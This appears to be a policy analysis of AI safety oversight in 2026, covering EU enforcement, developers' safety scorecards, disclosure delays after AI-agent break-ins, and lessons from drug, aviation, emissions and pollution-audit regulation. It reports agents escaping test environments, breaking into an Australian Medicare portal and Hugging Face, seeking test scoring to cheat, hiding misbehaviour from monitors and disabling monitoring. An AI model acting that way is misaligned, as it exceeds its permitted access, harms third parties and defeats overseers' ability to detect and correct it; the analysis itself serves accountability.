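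The Commission did not send a safety request to some leading developers because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in close dialogue with them. Dialogue may produce fuller answers than a formal letter, since engineers can speak more freely when lawyers aren't drafting their answers. But Article 101 mentions misleading information alongside requests under Article 91, and it is unclear whether a company could be fined for misleading officials in an informal conversation. The Commission could resolve this by formally asking each company to confirm its most important answers in writing.

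By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a restriction on a frontier model or the result of an evaluation under Article 92. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and some of the work may be confidential. Still, SaferAI, one of the organizations behind an open letter on enforcement, said the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years," according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That period ends in early February 2027. The letter's signatories argued that the whole system's credibility depends on using penalties when appropriate.

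Political pressure may make the Commission more cautious. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price." Most frontier developers are American, so ordering one of them to withdraw a model would probably provoke a similar reaction.

### Reading reports or testing models

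The main objection to the European system is that the AI Office still relies mostly on what developers report. A developer chooses many of the tests, interprets the results and explains in its model report why the risk is acceptable. The requests of August 2026 were for more of the same kind of evidence. A company that has missed a dangerous capability can answer them completely and honestly without revealing it.

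The European Commission says it does not intend to rely on developers' statements alone. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating AI agents. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become the chief scientific adviser.

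Testing models itself is a good alternative to relying on developers if the Commission can find enough people to do it. The Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides frontier models. Its scientific panel can advise and raise alerts, but 60 part-time experts cannot replace a permanent team that knows each model well. The office could best use a small team to test a few models thoroughly and compare the results with what their developers had reported. A large discrepancy would give it a reason to examine that developer's other reports more closely.

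## What developers have disclosed, and when

Researchers can check part of a developer's record without access to its models by comparing what the company promised with what it later published. Several groups have done this since 2023, and most companies scored poorly. But these scores measure disclosure, not conduct. A company may protect its models well without publishing anything about it, or publish an excellent policy that its staff ignore. In 2026, outsiders learned more about companies' conduct, and about how long they take to report problems, from a series of break-ins by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision).

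### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing their models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

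The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds, which limits the average to about 21 percent. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent.

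Neither a zero nor a point proves whether a company kept its promise. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models themselves, and others may withhold details of how they guard their weights because those details could help a thief. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show compliance, and suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after signing.

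### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 is easier to check because it included publishing a safety framework. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

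A young industry was bound to do badly against standards that older industries developed over decades, so comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore improve a lot by copying promises their competitors have already made.

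Some gaps would make the frameworks hard for a regulator to use. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own practices than to helping outsiders hold them accountable. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why.

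Even a perfect score would not show whether the company does what it has written. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outside reviewers should check this, and notes that Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commission such reviews.

The most recent independent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, three companies received a B+ or B- and the other six a D+ or lower, according to the institute's summary. No company got above a C- for existential safety, which covers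 companies' plans for dealing with the most extreme risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify the safety of any individual model.

The panel advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving its staff broad access to a model. It had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, fifteen days before an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website.

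### Dropping the pledge to pause

The experts also objected to changes in these companies' most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

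Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

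There is a reasonable argument for this condition. If Anthropic stopped while a rival was one month behind, the rival could release an equally dangerous model a month later, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But the condition also makes a pause least likely when several companies are close together, because each can cite the others' progress as a reason to continue. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several frameworks do, could let the whole industry lower its standards. The condition is also hard to check, since the size of a company's lead depends partly on models that its rivals have not released.

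A joint agreement would avoid some of these problems. In September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, which third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

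### The break-ins of 2026

Five companies or groups of incidents are not enough to compare developers fairly, but the dates show who found out first.

| When it happened | What happened | When the company knew | When the victim knew | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic models entered the systems of three organizations during tests | Unclear | Unclear | July 30, by Anthropic |
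| May | Google's Gemini entered several outside systems during a test | Unclear | Unclear | September, by Google |
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | By August 12 | September 11, from OpenAI's email of September 10 | September 24, by Australia's prime minister |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 20 | By July 16, from its own monitoring | July 16, by Hugging Face |
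| Unclear | Meta models entered outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | August 5, by Meta |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models to misconfigured tests. The public learned of the earliest case 91 to 120 days after it happened, depending on which day in April it occurred. For Google, the delay was 93 to 152 days. These figures do not show how long either company knew before the public did, because either may have discovered its break-in late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Anthropic had only recently discovered its cases.

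The table omits incidents that nobody has made public, including more than 50 at OpenAI alone by California's count. The state's complaint does not cover what other developers may have found. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also have more to disclose, so a longer list does not necessarily mean worse conduct. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that it began after the Hugging Face attack.

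### How the Medicare report took 83 days

The Medicare case has the best public record because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. On November 23, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged chronologically. Dates below are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on June 19 instead of June 18.

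| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw, informs Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
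| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) and other press reports counted the days from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email, which adds a day.

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. When Australia's Medicare web portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Ministers described the impact as low, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

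OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of the 83 days, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell the victim. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts." Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time and the company was reviewing a huge number of runs. But Services Australia confirmed the flaw within four days of first seeing the email, including a weekend. An early warning would have let the agency begin that work in August.

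OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information." The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

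The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had sent its warning to a mailbox that the public uses to report security flaws. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's security chief also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the break-in without the government's consent. Victims can have reasons to keep an incident quiet, so a law that requires a developer to tell only the victim may not inform the public.

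On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, together with six reports. The Medicare case was not among them. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track." Delaying publication in these cases makes sense because describing a flaw before the victim has fixed it would help other attackers, but that is not a reason to delay telling the victim.

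### How OpenAI learned about Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the July attack against it and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered this on July 20, nine days after the attack began. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI reported this incident quickly once it understood what had happened, but it did not discover the incident itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats this as a serious failure. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped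 their testing environment.

The Medicare break-in happened 23 days before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had discovered the break-in within a week or two, it would have known that its agents were getting into other people's systems and might have tightened its tests in time.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If an agent can switch off the system that records its behavior, even an honest company may not know there is anything to report. A regulator would then depend on victims to notice, and Services Australia apparently had noticed nothing before it read OpenAI's email.

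### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53 was already in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report either incident, since nobody has reported a death or injury. The provision on models that deceive their developers comes closer to applying, because the state alleges that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehavior from monitors. OpenAI could answer that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

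Because California keeps these reports confidential, it is unclear whether any company filed one anyway. The state's lawsuit relies on older laws, so the court may never decide whether SB 53 covered the attack.

If SB 53 had covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it. If it discovered the incident on August 12, its report would have been due on August 27, two weeks before it emailed the agency. New York's 72-hour rule, which starts in 2027, would have required a report by August 15. But August 12 was 54 days after the break-in, so a report filed on California's deadline would still have come 69 days after it. A shorter deadline doesn't reduce the time before discovery, and it gives companies another reason not to look hard for incidents. Under SB 53, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which would have helped Services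 Australia only if someone passed it on.

OpenAI has since proposed an amendment to SB 53 that would address the first part of the delay. It would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would be useful because failing to look for incidents would become a violation. Its value would depend on whether officials could inspect the monitoring, since a company might not know if its agents had disabled it.

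The EU's duty to report serious incidents may have applied to the Hugging Face attack, if the models involved were on the European market. Engadget reported that OpenAI said the agents used GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. GPT-5.6 had gone on general release three days before the attack began. OpenAI might argue that the version in the test, which had weaker safeguards, was not the one it sold. The European Commission has asked the company about its recent incidents, but it is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal incident report.

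Services Australia wrote in a briefing for its minister that the break-in had no regulatory implications. Australia does prohibit computer intrusions, and a government task force is considering whether anyone committed an offense. A law written for human hackers would be difficult to apply if no employee intended or knew about the break-in. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

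### Investigators the companies invited

OpenAI let outside groups examine the Hugging Face attack. These included METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to control them. The groups published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had said that its models were trying to get secret information they could use to cheat on a test, but METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. The difference matters because better protection of the answers might not stop an agent that is interested in the scoring.

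When a company invites outsiders to investigate, they can correct its account, so their findings are more useful than a report the company writes alone. But the company decides whether to invite anyone, and the investigators need its records. They also have no power to make the company answer questions if it stops cooperating.

### What government inquiries can compel

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California's investigators learned of incidents that OpenAI had not made public, but Bonta's office says the company still has not answered its "detailed questions." The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which could prompt employees and other victims to do so.

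The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry. An official confirmed it on September 30, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can order companies to file special reports. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

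These powers could fill many of the gaps in the table of break-ins. The FTC could order every leading developer to list the incidents it knows about, with the dates it discovered each one and told the victim. Because the FTC has authority over deceptive business practices, it could then compare each company's internal records with what the company had told customers about safety. But the FTC normally keeps the material it collects confidential, so the public might learn little unless the agency published a study or brought a case.

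Senator Hawley has opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator's letter has no legal force, but a committee can subpoena documents or testimony. If the company defies the subpoena, the Senate can refer the matter to prosecutors or ask a court to order compliance. Either route can take months. A public hearing may work faster, because executives have to answer in front of customers and investors, and lying to Congress is a crime.

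Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Their committees could request the internal logs behind each disclosure. Those logs would show when an employee or a monitoring system first recorded a break-in, which may be earlier than when the company says it knew.

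## Precedents from drugs, aircraft, car emissions and factory audits

Governments depended on companies for safety evidence long before AI. Drug companies test their own drugs, Boeing employees helped certify Boeing's aircraft, Volkswagen ran emissions tests on its own cars, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Regulators checked this evidence in different ways, some of which worked much better than others. Gujarat is the most useful case because researchers tested a new auditing system there in a randomized experiment.

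### Drug trials and the FDA

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to run and pay for the trials, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a say in how they are run. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines what the agency's methods could offer regulators of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to the institute, the FDA has to approve the protocols a company will use for testing. This makes it harder for the company to pick a convenient test after seeing the results.

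When a drug company applies for FDA approval, it submits data on individual patients as well as its own summary, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with patients' records. If the evidence is incomplete or unconvincing, the FDA can refuse approval, which bars the company from selling the drug.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the Ada Lovelace study, argued in an interview with Hendrix for *An FDA for AI?* that a similar approval gate would reduce information asymmetry in AI by putting the burden of proof on developers. In *What Does the FDA Do?*, the AI Now Institute also values this feature of drug regulation. It argues that when agencies act only after something has gone wrong, the hardest work falls on people with few resources, and penalties often come too late to repair the harm.

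Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She was still asking in November 1961, when doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in other countries but few in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

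Some of the AI bills would set the kind of deadline that Congress abolished for drugs. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, for example, a developer could release a model if the NSA didn't finish its review in time. Kelsey's experience suggests that a reviewer with such a deadline needs at least the power to declare a submission incomplete and restart the review period.

The comparison with AI is weaker for what the FDA measures. A drug company applies for approval to treat a particular disease, and the agency weighs the benefit to those patients against the side effects. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators must evaluate safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has neglected effectiveness. Evaluating both is hard for a model that people use for everything from tax returns to biology. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that FDA-style review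 fits finished applications best and might face intractable problems with foundation models.

But a regulator could ask narrower questions than whether a model is good for everything, such as whether it helps novices make a biological weapon. A developer can test this with something like a drug trial, by giving two randomly assigned groups a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills and letting only one group use the model. The main problem is time. A drug stays chemically the same through years of trials, and the FDA usually aims to complete the review of a standard application alone in about 10 months. An AI developer might have replaced its model by then.

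An AI regulator would at least have far fewer applicants than the FDA, but it might depend on them for money as well as evidence. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review, and the AI Now Institute warns that an agency's funding can make it beholden to industry. A company has to pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it can't punish a refusal by withholding payment, but the industry negotiates the fee program with the agency every five years.

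### Boeing and the 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* models AI licensing on aircraft certification, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, likens a testing regime that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has helped make flying very safe. But in March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

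The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor in use gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

Boeing employees carried out part of the certification. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so the law lets it delegate work to a manufacturer's staff, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure.

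Boeing did not tell the FAA some of the most important facts about MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report the test to the FAA, even though safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The company later extended MCAS to lower speeds without informing the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had a financial stake in that decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

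Congressional investigators also found that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down the fact that it was a new system "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny," Good Morning America reported. AI developers could similarly describe a major update as minor under any law that exempts minor updates.

Better information would not have solved everything. The investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing," according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blames regulatory capture. It also notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with the rules, and takes this as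 evidence that the rules were inadequate. The head of the FAA denied that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve. A developer could likewise comply with the state AI laws and still release a dangerous model.

In December 2020, Congress reformed the system but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Before the agency delegates approval of a critical new design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react. The reform also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

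The disclosure duty would transfer well to AI because it covers specific facts that inspectors can look for in company records. The FAA's technical checks would transfer less well. Its engineers can repeat a flight test and have agreed standards for how often a critical part may fail, while AI testers have neither a settled list of tests nor an agreed failure rate. Aircraft manufacturers take years to develop a new model, whereas an AI developer may release several in a year. Airliner crashes are also obvious, but Services Australia did not notice OpenAI's break-in until it read the company's email.

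Both industries have only a few leading companies. That makes close supervision practical, because a regulator can get to know each one well. It also makes tough enforcement harder, since a government may hesitate to suspend the products of a company the country depends on.

### Volkswagen and the road test

In the United States, car manufacturers test their own vehicles for emissions and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which retests some of the vehicles. The cars run on rollers in a laboratory and follow a fixed pattern of speeds. Because the procedure is public and always the same, a regulator can repeat a company's test and compare one car with another.

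Volkswagen exploited this predictability. Its diesel cars contained software that detected the test from signs like the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the difference, because the software would have detected that test too.

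Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had hired them to study diesel cars, and they drove three with portable measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, so it was possible to pass the road test.

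The researchers' measurements gave regulators evidence but did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The EPA and California then refused to certify Volkswagen's new diesel models until it explained the results. Withholding the certificates got Volkswagen to admit the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software.

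Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, so even honest developers have a similar problem. Regulators could test models under realistic conditions as well as in standard tests, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars.

The researchers had two advantages that AI testers often lack. They were measuring a known gas against a numerical limit, and they could get the cars without Volkswagen's help. Anyone can pay to use a released AI model, but its developer can usually see what testers ask and can quickly alter the model, whereas Volkswagen could not secretly change a car the researchers already had. Published model weights are more like a car in this respect, because testers can run them on their own computers.

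### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test whether outside auditors would report more honestly if plants no longer chose and paid them.

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required many of the most polluting plants to get an audit every year. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could disqualify an auditor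 for a false report and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

But the plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them, and companies went to court to have the scheme abolished because the board did not follow up on them.

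### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
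| Fee | Negotiable, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in the first year |
| Re-checks of readings | Very little oversight | A random 20 percent, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, typically about 10 days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched. If a is the auditor's reading of a pollutant, b is the re-check and s is the standard deviation of the re-checks for that pollutant, the difference is

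(a − b) / s.

A result of zero means the readings match, and a negative result means the auditor reported less pollution than the re-check found. The researchers averaged the differences separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two figures to get an overall score. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

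Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. This let them compare the accuracy of reports under both systems.

### Fewer false reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particle emissions from their boilers, but re-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the re-check readings. The auditors were apparently making up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

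Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant, across all pollutants. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors still misreported some readings. For particles, 39 percent of their readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the re-checks.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants in the new system than in the old one. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives made the old reports inaccurate, since a firm that lacked skill or equipment would have made mistakes at both kinds of plant. It also suggests that licensing auditors on their qualifications would not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified.

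### Less pollution from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the average difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

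The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 percent when it was more than 10 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to pollute less because they had little to fear from an honest report.

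An AI regulator should expect the same response. If the fine for failing an audit is small, honest auditors will give the public better information but may not change what the developer does.

The reform also did not raise the share of plants that submitted audits, which stayed at about 70 percent each year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants tended not to submit one. A regulator that improves its auditors therefore still has to pursue companies that avoid audits.

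### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment, re-checks or a higher fee did the most good, because all four applied to every plant in the new system. The fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. The study had too few plants to test each change separately. It is therefore evidence for the four changes combined, and anyone who cites it to show that a developer should not pay its own auditor is claiming more than the researchers found.

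The bonuses began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses started, while the old system had no such jump. The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that re-checks also helped by themselves, as auditors in the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had recently re-checked one of their plants.

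Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts would work poorly alone. An auditor who was paid more but not re-checked could keep the money and still invent the readings. An auditor chosen by the plant would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor could not do the work properly if the fee did not cover its cost.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted much of the new system throughout the state. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence who audits a plant. The rules also require checks on the auditors' accuracy. But the plants pay for the audits again, at a fixed price. The state apparently decided that the source of the money mattered less than whether plants could use it to choose or reward an auditor.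 That is plausible, but the experiment did not test a system in which plants pay a fixed price.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the experimental system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the estimates relied on strong assumptions and that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

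### Choosing auditors for AI developers

AI developers could also shop for lenient auditors. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warned about "evaluator shopping" and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund. These suggestions are close to the Gujarat system, and notably come from a company that the evaluators would examine. But they are optional in the framework, whose basic requirement would let each developer hire its own evaluator.

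An AI audit would be harder to re-check than a pollution reading. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong or lying. But their results for the same AI model could differ widely because one team is better at drawing out its abilities. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the most serious risks, including loss of control. If a regulator paid AI auditors to match a second team's results, it might reward both teams for missing the same danger. It could instead pay a bonus to a team that found a problem the other had missed.

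A regulator could still check whether an auditor had run the tests in its report by having someone else repeat them. The developer would need to keep an exact copy of the model from the time of the audit, because it might update the model several times in 10 days, whereas a plant in Gujarat was unlikely to change much in that time. Repeating the tests would expose invented results, but it would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right tests.

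Because there are few AI developers, a regulator needs to re-check a larger share of their audits. If it re-checks each audit with a probability of 20 percent, it has about a 96 percent chance of re-checking at least one audit by an auditor who falsifies them for 15 companies, but only a 36 percent chance if the auditor has two clients. The regulator should therefore re-check every audit of a frontier developer, which would be feasible because there would be so few.

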